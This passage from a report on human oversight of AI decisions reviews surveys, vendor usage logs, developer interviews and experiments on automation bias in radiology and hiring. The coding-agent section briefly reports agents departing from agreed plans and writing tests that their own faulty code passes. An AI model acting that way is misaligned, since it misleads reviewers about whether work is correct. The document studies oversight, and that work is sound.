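| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
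| Act with some autonomy, but need a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

Few firms used agents for the most sensitive decisions. No more than 9% used them, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

Both surveys report a figure of 2%, but in the 2024 survey it is a share of uses and in the 2026 survey it is a share of firms, about two out of 105. Neither is a share of decisions. In the 2024 survey, a fraud filter that approves or blocks millions of card payments counted as one use, and so did a tool that an analyst opens once a month. In the 2026 survey, a bank with one highly autonomous agent and 200 that only give advice would be in the 2%. An agent in the row for predefined rules may not need anyone to approve a particular action if it stays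 within those rules, so some decisions that nobody looks at could come from the 46%.

Firms also apply these labels to their own systems. If a loan officer accepts every recommendation, the firm can still call the software decision support, much as SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information to lenders. Data protection law gives firms a reason to prefer this label, and the ICO's findings on automated recruitment suggest that such mislabelling happens in practice.

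Firms find it harder to answer with a convenient label when surveys ask about specific practices. In the 2026 survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had a company-wide AI policy or set of principles, but DIGIT reports that only around half had ongoing monitoring and a similar share reviewed their systems periodically. In 2024, 34% of firms told the Bank of England that they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partly understood it, largely because they had bought models from other companies. Bought-in systems have since grown from 33% to 39% of the total, although the two surveys had different respondents. A reviewer at a firm that only partly understands its software will find it hard to meet the ICO's draft test for meaningful involvement.

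### What one company's logs show

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regularly publishes an analysis of how people use them. The analysis sorts conversations into five types of interaction, then groups these into automation, where Claude largely does the task for the user, and augmentation, where the user learns, refines the work with Claude or gets feedback on it.

In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the share of "directive" conversations, in which the user delegates a complete task, had risen from 27% to 39%, and that automation had overtaken augmentation. By November 2025 the order had reversed, and Anthropic classified 52% of conversations on its chat service as augmentation and 45% as automation. The augmentation share was 53% by February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

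The chat records do not show a steady move towards handing over whole tasks. But they leave out the software that companies connect directly to Claude, where no person need be present when the model answers. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that automation remained dominant in this software. Automation's share then fell sharply in the February data, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows were classified, not in how companies worked. The automation shares for both chat and connected software can therefore change for reasons that have little to do with people's willingness to delegate.

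By mid-2026 many users had also moved from chatting to giving Claude longer tasks through the programming tool Claude Code and a tool called Cowork. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) used an automated classifier to rate how much Claude decided for itself in each session, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Websites and games scored high, while translations and calculations scored low because they leave little to decide. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of the 31 kinds of output, with an average difference of 0.37 points.

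About two-thirds of that difference arose because people delegated more of the same tasks. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, compared with one human prompt in the median Claude Code session. The gap narrowed but remained when sessions used the same model, so Anthropic concluded that the product probably mattered more than the model. If that is right, employers who choose a tool are also partly choosing how their staff will divide the work. The comparison can't settle this, because people who already want to delegate may pick Claude Code for that reason.

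None of these measures shows whether people check Claude's work. Someone who sends one prompt may spend an hour correcting the post afterwards or publish it unread, and the session would look the same. Low autonomy does not guarantee good oversight either. A translation gives Claude few choices, but a user who cannot read the other language cannot tell whether it is right.

Anthropic also found that people stay involved when the work is more valuable. It matched each work conversation to the occupation whose workers usually do the task. For tasks from the best-paid third of occupations, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn as for tasks from the worst-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic suggests that this looks more like helping workers than displacing them. That is plausible for the sessions it observed, but tasks that firms have fully automated may not appear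 in those sessions, because people may no longer use chat to do them.

Logs from a single vendor also don't represent the whole economy. Computer and mathematical occupations make up roughly 30% of Claude use but only 4% of employment in the United States, and errors in code are easier to find than errors in hiring. The logs include little driving, food preparation or construction, and little of the applicant screening and shift scheduling that employers do with other companies' software.

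### What users want from AI

In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying Claude users. It linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to their usage, with privacy protections. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Their hopes for the next decade were mostly about working with AI. They wanted it to take over tedious work and leave them meaningful work, with the gains shared widely.

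Users who delegated the most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and sense of meaning at work. Early-career workers were the most worried about losing their jobs and gave the highest estimates of how much of their work AI could already do.

The survey does not show that delegation makes people happier with their jobs. People who feel secure may delegate more readily, and many respondents could probably choose which tasks to give away. Managers made up 23% of the sample, about three times their share of American employment. A programmer who hands over the tests and keeps the design is in a different position from a supermarket employee whose shifts are suddenly set by software, and the survey reached very few people in situations like the supermarket employee's.

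### How developers oversee coding agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, studied the checking that surveys and logs mostly don't record. They interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about overseeing coding agents at work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

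Much of the developers' effort came before the agent wrote anything. Some maintained detailed instructions or lists of things the agent must never delete, while others accepted the default settings. One used agents that another team had set up and did not think their own team had chosen the model. Developers also agreed a plan with the agent and divided large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. One had learned to do this after leaving an agent alone on a project. The agent would make an important technical decision in one part, forget it, and decide differently hours later.

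Developers rarely watched agents as they worked, and most never chose to look at the agent's reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the tasks were small, so the agent soon finished and the developer could inspect the result. Stepping in halfway also worked badly. One developer found that a misdirected agent did not recover when corrected, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

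Developers' reluctance to watch AI write code is less dangerous than the same reluctance would be in the process plants Bainbridge wrote about, because a developer can usually throw away bad code before anyone runs it. It would be much riskier with an agent that can send payments or change a live database, where a review afterwards may come too late.

Developers reviewed the finished code more closely when more was at stake. One read and approved every line, because colleagues working on connected systems relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another was content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration.

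Careful review was slow for two main reasons. Developers took longer to understand code they hadn't written, and one spent considerable time working out how to change a font size. They also felt they had to reread everything after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code.

This changes the earlier calculation of when AI saves time, which assumed that a person redoes a failed version by hand. If the agent tries again instead, and each attempt fails with probability *r*, the reviewer needs an average of 1/(1 − r) checks. That is 1.25 checks if one attempt in five fails, and two if half of them fail. In the second case, a task that takes an hour by hand is worth giving to the agent only if each check takes less than 30 minutes.

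To save time, some developers judged the code by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it, and others treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Both shortcuts are risky, because agents depart from their plans and tests miss some faults. Some developers had the agent write the tests too, so one misunderstanding of the task could produce both faulty code and a test that the code passes.

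The study covered only seventeen experienced developers, most of them at one company, so it can't show how common these habits are. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect people with less experience to have more trouble. The study also predates much of the shift to long-running tasks that Anthropic described in June 2026. If developers skipped live monitoring because tasks finished quickly, they may have had to change their approach since.

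Some of the developers' methods would not transfer to decisions about people. Careful instructions and tests may improve every ranking that recruitment software produces, but the ICO would not count them as human involvement in a decision about a particular applicant.

### When there is too much to read

Some companies now redesign jobs around AI instead of adding a check to existing ones. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that were using Claude at the time, so it probably leaves out firms that tried it and gave up. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces.

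Anthropic's staff have handed more work to AI than most. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. The same employees, followed over time, also produced more as they adopted new tools. Anthropic sells these tools, and the figures measure how much work people completed, not how many errors it contained.

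The agents produced more than people could comfortably read. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 20 hours for meetings, decisions and unaided work. If the agents' output doubled, reading it would fill the whole week, leaving no time to look up sources or correct mistakes.

Employees responded by doing what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", building tools to make the agents' activity visible and monitoring whole sequences of automated tasks. In levels-of-automation terms, they moved from being "in the loop" towards being "on the loop". A smaller share of the technical jobs also went to junior staff, and hiring managers placed more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise.

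Monitoring tools can't make up for the reading that employees no longer do unless they direct attention to incorrect outputs. As with selective routing, the company can check this only by having people review some of the outputs that the tools did not flag.

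## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

An organisation's records rarely show which AI outputs were wrong, so researchers can't use surveys or usage logs to count the errors reviewers miss. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer to every case and control what the AI recommends, so they can compare people who see a right recommendation, a wrong one or none.

### Do people and AI do better together?

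*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together.

The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. Suppose people score 70 on a test, the AI scores 80, people working with the AI score 76, and the standard deviation is 10. Before the correction, people working with the AI score 0.6 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.4 lower than the AI alone.

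On average, people working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone and 0.23 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are mostly about human review.

The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. One team's experiments illustrate this, because they used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

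| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That fits the bird result, where the combination did better than either alone. But part of the contrast comes from comparing the combination with the stronger partner. When people are stronger, they only have to improve on their own work. People gained more from the AI when it was stronger (0.74), but they then had to beat its higher score.

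About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose among fixed options. On these tasks, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. On tasks such as writing or making images, they did better, by 0.19. Only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, so this gain could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A possible reason for the difference is that writing has routine parts a person can hand to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

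These experiments mostly predate today's language models. The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments, extracts their results and updates the analysis. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report its results up to 26 October 2026, which cover only generative AI:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
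| AI studied | Mostly older kinds | Generative only |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The pattern has therefore held despite the change in technology. But only 171 of the 1,955 results included how the AI performed on its own, so the bottom-right figure is based on far less evidence than the one above it. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, which would not reveal every kind of mistake. The analysis also excludes papers still awaiting peer review, so it probably lags behind the newest models.

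Both analyses found that results varied greatly between experiments, and that most of this variation was not due to chance. An average of −0.35 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular workplace, but it does show that an organisation cannot assume complementarity, even with an excellent AI. In one experiment that Margondai and colleagues cite, doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

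### Following wrong advice

The most often cited experiment on automation bias in medicine is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram they saw a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

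| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column shows the catch rate. The radiologists also overrode about a fifth of the correct suggestions, which is their false override rate. Over all 40 mammograms, these figures imply that the inexperienced group graded 62% correctly, the moderately experienced group 64% and the very experienced group 71%. The suggestions were correct 70% of the time, so only the very experienced group did better than the suggestions, by about one percentage point.

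Under the formula for when review reduces errors, even the very experienced group would help only if the AI were wrong more than 28% of the time. A hospital is unlikely to buy an AI with that error rate. This suggests that a reviewer's seniority is weak evidence that the review works. It doesn't mean that radiologists should stop checking, because their catch rate might be different with a better system and some errors matter much more than others.

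The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong advice, since it also includes the benefit of correct advice. Comparisons with unaided reading are more informative. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel), with and without an AI that sometimes raised false alarms. On the false-alarm cases, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

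Here experience seems to have protected readers completely, although 30 readings per group is a small number. One explanation is that a false alarm directs the reader to a particular spot, where an expert can see that nothing is wrong. If the AI misses something, the reader gets no such prompt. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The median reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers found, fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also fixed their gaze less often and for less time in these cases. At least some apparently missed the cancer because they looked less, not because they weighed the evidence and sided with the AI.

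People also follow wrong advice from language models. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave some consultants tasks within the AI's abilities and others a task just beyond them. According to Margondai and colleagues, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks within its abilities and worked 25.1% faster, but on the task beyond its abilities they were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than consultants without AI.

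### Rejecting right advice

Radiologists can also make too little use of a good AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, the latest version of the radiology paper mentioned earlier, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's estimated probability of disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five chest specialists.

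The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's and each reading took 4% longer, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Having the clinical history, which the AI had not used, reduced their error by 4%, so they had something to add. But an ideal combination of their estimates and the AI's would have scored only 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

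The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a disease was absent and worse when it was unsure. They also did worse with the AI in cases where, working alone, they were confident that the patient was healthy. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the two mistakes mentioned earlier, underweighting the AI's estimate and treating it as independent evidence.

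An invented example shows how the second mistake can do harm. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow on a patient's X-ray raises the probability to 50%. This is a fourfold increase in the odds, from 1:4 to 1:1. The AI sees the same shadow and also reports 50%. A radiologist who counts this as fresh evidence raises the odds fourfold again, to 4:1, or a probability of 80%. The right answer is still close to 50%, because the AI has added almost no new information. Giving the AI less weight would reduce this error, but it would also mean making less use of the AI's confident and accurate predictions.

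Recruiters in another experiment undermined good advice in a similar way. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software job that required strong mathematics. The applications came from the records of an international skills survey, so Dell'Acqua knew each applicant's mathematics score. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and up to $20 more for accuracy. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, then assessed 32 without it. Some worked without AI, while the others had AI advice and knew roughly how accurate it was.

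| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| About 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 seconds |
| About 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the 85% AI were "falling asleep at the wheel", and that firms may get better results by giving people a less accurate AI. The difference in time supports the first conclusion and is what the effort model predicts. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. Recruiters with the worse AI made only about one percentage point more correct decisions, and a difference that large would arise by chance about half the time. They also scored higher on a ten-point measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

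Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters with the 85% AI would have been far more accurate if they had simply copied it. They rejected about a quarter of its recommendations, and to end up at 74% they must have overruled many more correct recommendations than incorrect ones. On this reading, they interfered too much. The two interpretations are compatible, because a recruiter can spend less time on an application and still override the AI on a hunch. The experiment gives a reason to buy the worse AI only if a person must make the final decision, and even then the reason is weak.

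Collins also doubts that the result would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" instead of "well" and making "a few" mistakes instead of "some", so the recruiters may have responded to the wording as much as to the accuracy figures.

### Discriminatory recommendations

Discrimination is harder to catch than a misread scan, because it may be visible only across many decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether professionals would correct discrimination. First, 528 members of the public added up numbers for five minutes, then decided how much of a loan to repay. Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each saw 12 pairs of these people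 and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to.

About a third of the professionals chose unaided. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected the AI's grade. The researchers also told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

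Participants followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to choose women over otherwise similar men. This tendency disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and against Italian applicants.

Yet participants did not follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than participants without AI, although most would have earned more by following every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this reluctance as algorithm aversion. Their results show that reviewers can resist most of an AI's influence and still let its bias affect their choices, because whether they reject a recommendation depends little on whether it is discriminatory.

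The experiment paid participants according to how well the people they chose performed, with no reward for being fair. The discriminatory AI predicted performance more accurately (91% in the hiring task, compared with about 85% for the fair AI), so a participant who noticed the bias had a financial reason to go along with it. Managers with a target to meet may be in the same position, and in follow-up interviews participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Participants might have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, even if they had all the information they needed.

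### When to expect each failure

No experiment here varied all the relevant conditions, but some patterns recur. People tended to follow wrong advice when they lacked experience or when the AI had just given a series of right answers. They were also prone to error when the AI overlooked something, which left them nothing to inspect. They tended to reject right advice when they were sure of themselves. Experience can increase that risk. Dell'Acqua's more experienced recruiters gained the most from the AI that was 75% accurate but did worse than the others with the almost perfect one.

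People who judge applicants also have their own preferences and get little feedback on their choices. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained about this and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

The same people can make both mistakes. The radiologists in Dratsch's study accepted most of the wrong suggestions and did not follow a fifth of the right ones. An employer that responds to one mistake by telling staff to trust the AI more, or less, is therefore likely to make the other more common. A remedy has to help people tell right outputs from wrong ones.

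### Tests of remedies

One common proposal is that people should record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues had 35 of their radiologists read 50 cases unaided, then read them again with the AI. They found no evidence that the order of readings affected diagnostic quality, although they did not set out to test this proposal. The procedure also takes more time, since it requires two readings per case and a reading took nearly three minutes on average. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, hiding the AI's estimate altogether from the people who decided the uncertain cases made no detectable difference to accuracy.

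Making a first judgement also doesn't guarantee that people will look again after seeing the AI's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output and gave reasons for any change. They sometimes changed a grade because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Its agreement had reassured them, but they had not necessarily looked at the image again.

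In the 2024 meta-analysis, explaining the AI's output made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the output was explained. This could be because language models give better explanations than older systems, or because the experiments that included explanations differed in other ways. Improvement over working alone is also an incomplete test. If the AI is usually right, an explanation that persuades people to accept more of its output, right or wrong, will raise their accuracy but make them worse at catching its errors. In the Joint Research Centre's study, professionals could see that gender had lowered an applicant's grade, but their oversight still didn't prevent the discrimination.

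*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that language models make automation bias more likely because they write fluently and confidently. None of the studies it found had tested this directly.

Making AI more transparent can make some people feel worse about their work. Margondai and colleagues combined simulations with data from 557 people who make decisions in organisations. They found that transparency features helped people trust AI to the right degree, but also affected how much autonomy people felt they had. The features suited people who scored high on openness to new experience and bothered extraverts.

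The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from displaying the AI's confidence, which might be expected to show people when to be careful. The radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities did worse in the cases where those probabilities indicated uncertainty. An uncertain estimate may be more useful for the software that routes cases than for the person who receives them.

Warnings have not reliably helped people catch AI errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays despite being told that the system was unreliable. The professionals in Germany and Italy followed the generic AI no less than the fair one despite the warning about discrimination, but no group used the generic AI without a warning, so the study can't isolate the warning's effect. Dell'Acqua's recruiters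 did follow the AI less when the instructions described it as less accurate. But a general warning doesn't identify which outputs are wrong. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a warning leads reviewers to reject an extra tenth of its outputs at random. For every 1,000 outputs, they will reject 5 more wrong ones and 95 more right ones.

Training might work better if it taught people to recognise the AI's typical mistakes, but these experiments provide little direct evidence. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, explained how the AI worked, and tested their understanding before they began. Dell'Acqua gave recruiters feedback on 12 practice decisions. Neither group learned to use the AI well, but the training may still have helped somewhat, since neither study had an untrained group for comparison. Dratsch's experiment suggests avoiding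 practice sets with no wrong suggestions, like the one it used.

Agarwal and colleagues randomly offered some of the radiologists a chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this made no significant difference either. This would make sense if the radiologists were already trying hard and went wrong because they misjudged how to combine two sources of evidence. Bonuses could still help where the problem is lack of effort, as with a reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading.

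A newer approach is to have AI systems criticise each other. In experiments on debate, capable models argue about the answer to a question and a weaker judge decides who is right. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which debate raised judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. In other settings the gains were smaller or absent. An employer would have to pay for several models to produce the arguments and for a person's time to follow them.

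The most promising results come from dividing the task so that the person no longer reviews everything. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average gain over the better of the two working alone was 0.22, but this could easily have been chance. The 2026 analysis, which had more experiments, found that some division of labour was associated with significantly better results than either people alone or the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, because researchers may divide the work only in tasks that suit it. The fact-checking experiment gives more direct support, because it compared different arrangements and the most accurate ones let the AI decide the cases where it was confident.

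### From the laboratory to the workplace

The radiologists' and recruiters' decisions in these experiments didn't affect real patients or job applicants, and participants didn't have to explain mistakes to a patient, a manager or a court. It isn't clear which way this biases the results. People who are accountable might check more carefully, or they might accept the AI's output because an override is harder to justify. The radiology study is somewhat reassuring, since its participants were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who first read the same X-rays for real patients.

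The error rates are a more serious problem. Three in ten of Dratsch's test suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept. The mix of cases can also be unrealistic. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how radiologists respond to AI and to an unusually high rate of cancer, using a set of mammograms in which half the women had the disease. In ordinary screening, fewer than one in a hundred have it. A reviewer who expects cancer in every other case will probably search harder than one who rarely finds any, so catch rates from such experiments may be too high for routine work. Frequent obvious errors may also lead reviewers to distrust the AI, which could raise the experimental catch rate further and make the false override rate unrealistic too.

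Most of the experiments were also short. Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked for about an hour, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals made 12 choices. That is too little time for people to learn how an AI tends to behave, or to become complacent after months in which it is hardly ever wrong. It is also too little time to measure changes in reviewers' own skills. The Swedish screening trial described in the next section followed real patients instead.

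The experiments also provide little evidence about how well people review the work of agents. Most randomised trials of generative AI have given people a chatbot that cannot act by itself, and the studies of radiologists and recruiters showed people one recommendation at a time. Someone reviewing the result of several hours' work by an agent has to decide which parts to check as well as whether to agree with them. Catch rates measured on single X-rays or CVs don't account for errors in the parts a reviewer never opens.

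## Evidence from human review in deployed systems

Outside the laboratory, evidence on whether a decision was right exists only for the people a decision-maker selects, such as the defendants a judge releases before trial. An employer cannot observe how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. This is called the selective labels problem.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them later miss a court date or commit an offence. An algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people, 12 of whom missed court or offended. The judge jailed the other ten, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. The algorithm's total could be anywhere from 12, which is better than the judge's 16, to 22, which is worse. Researchers who study real decisions have to account for these missing outcomes.

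### One radiologist or two

The gap is smaller in cancer screening, because a cancer that radiologists miss often causes symptoms later. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to screening with or without AI. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers missed at screening and diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

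Without AI, two radiologists read every scan. With AI, software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, among which cancer is much more common, as The Hospitalist explains. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. It never cleared a scan by itself, and its score determined only whether a second radiologist would read the scan.

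| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that an earlier analysis found a 44% reduction in reading workload. The largest possible reduction was 50%, if every scan had a single reader. In case fewer readers found fewer cancers, the researchers set a safety limit of three detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual five, according to Healthcare in Europe. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, the detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without.

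The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 35% fewer with the AI arrangement to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to show that the AI arrangement was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it succeeded because the whole range was within that limit.

Selective labels may exaggerate the gap between the two detection rates, 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The published rates imply that radiologists with AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, but their group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. The two groups were almost the same size and presumably had similar numbers of tumours, so most of the extra cancers were probably of a kind that remained undiscovered in the other group throughout the follow-up. Some would have become dangerous later, and others might never have caused harm. Such tumours don't count as misses for the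 radiologists without AI, because nobody knows the tumours are there.

The trial compared two complete arrangements, so it can't separate the effect of the risk scores from the effect of the marks on the scans. It also doesn't show how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes, or whether two readers with AI would have found still more. Only 16 radiologists took part (AJMC, 2026). But the trial makes the comparison most relevant to a hospital that already pays two radiologists to read every scan.

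Another way to divide the work is to keep the AI's assessment separate from the human ones. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the scan went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than conventional reading. The AI could not bias the first two readings, but radiologists still had to do both.

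### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that were hiring for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. The firms had constant trouble keeping staff, and half of the workers who left did so within 99 days.

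The firms introduced the test at different times in different places, so the researchers could compare hires that managers made with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they had useful information that the test didn't include, more exceptions should have led to better results. The managers also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays to get more productive workers. In the firms that recorded output per hour, Hoffman and colleagues found no evidence that exceptions raised it.

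To deal with selective labels, the researchers used applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. Green applicants passed over for a red one stayed roughly 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants passed over for a red one stayed roughly 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for a yellow one stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The method doesn't directly measure outcomes for applicants the firm never hired, who may have been different.

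The data also record hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turned a job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would seem to have overruled the test. The results held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. The study is good evidence for restraining managers who make many exceptions, but weaker evidence for removing managers' discretion altogether, because no firm tried that.

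*A Brave New World of Hiring* handles selective labels differently, by following applicants into their later careers. This includes people the original employer would have rejected, since they can find work elsewhere. An AI assessment tool predicted applicants' later success in employment substantially better than human recruiters did. But success elsewhere depends on the choices of other employers, who may share the same prejudices, and it isn't the same as performance in the job they first applied for.

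### AI interviews and human decisions

An employer can also have AI gather information and leave the judgement to a person. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested this with about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, based on the interview and a standardised test.

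The firm's recruiters expected the AI to do worse, but 9.73% of the applicants it interviewed received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a person. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 17% more likely to be hired and still in the job a month later. Making more offers would by itself produce some of this increase. But among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be employed after a month. If recruiters had simply lowered their standards, the new hires should have been more likely to leave. The 2026 version of the paper adds that the people hired were no less productive.

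The recruiters gave the AI's interviews slightly higher scores than their own, but relied on those scores less. An interview score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about ten percentage points if the recruiter had conducted the interview, and by about seven if the AI had. With AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to the language test. The experiment can't show whether this was algorithm aversion or a reasonable response to having only a record of the interview.

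Reviewing the AI's interviews also took longer. Among successful applicants who applied remotely, the median time from interview to decision was 6.7 days with the AI and 2.6 days with a human interviewer. The AI could interview people at any hour, but their applications then waited for a recruiter, and the whole process took about three days longer.

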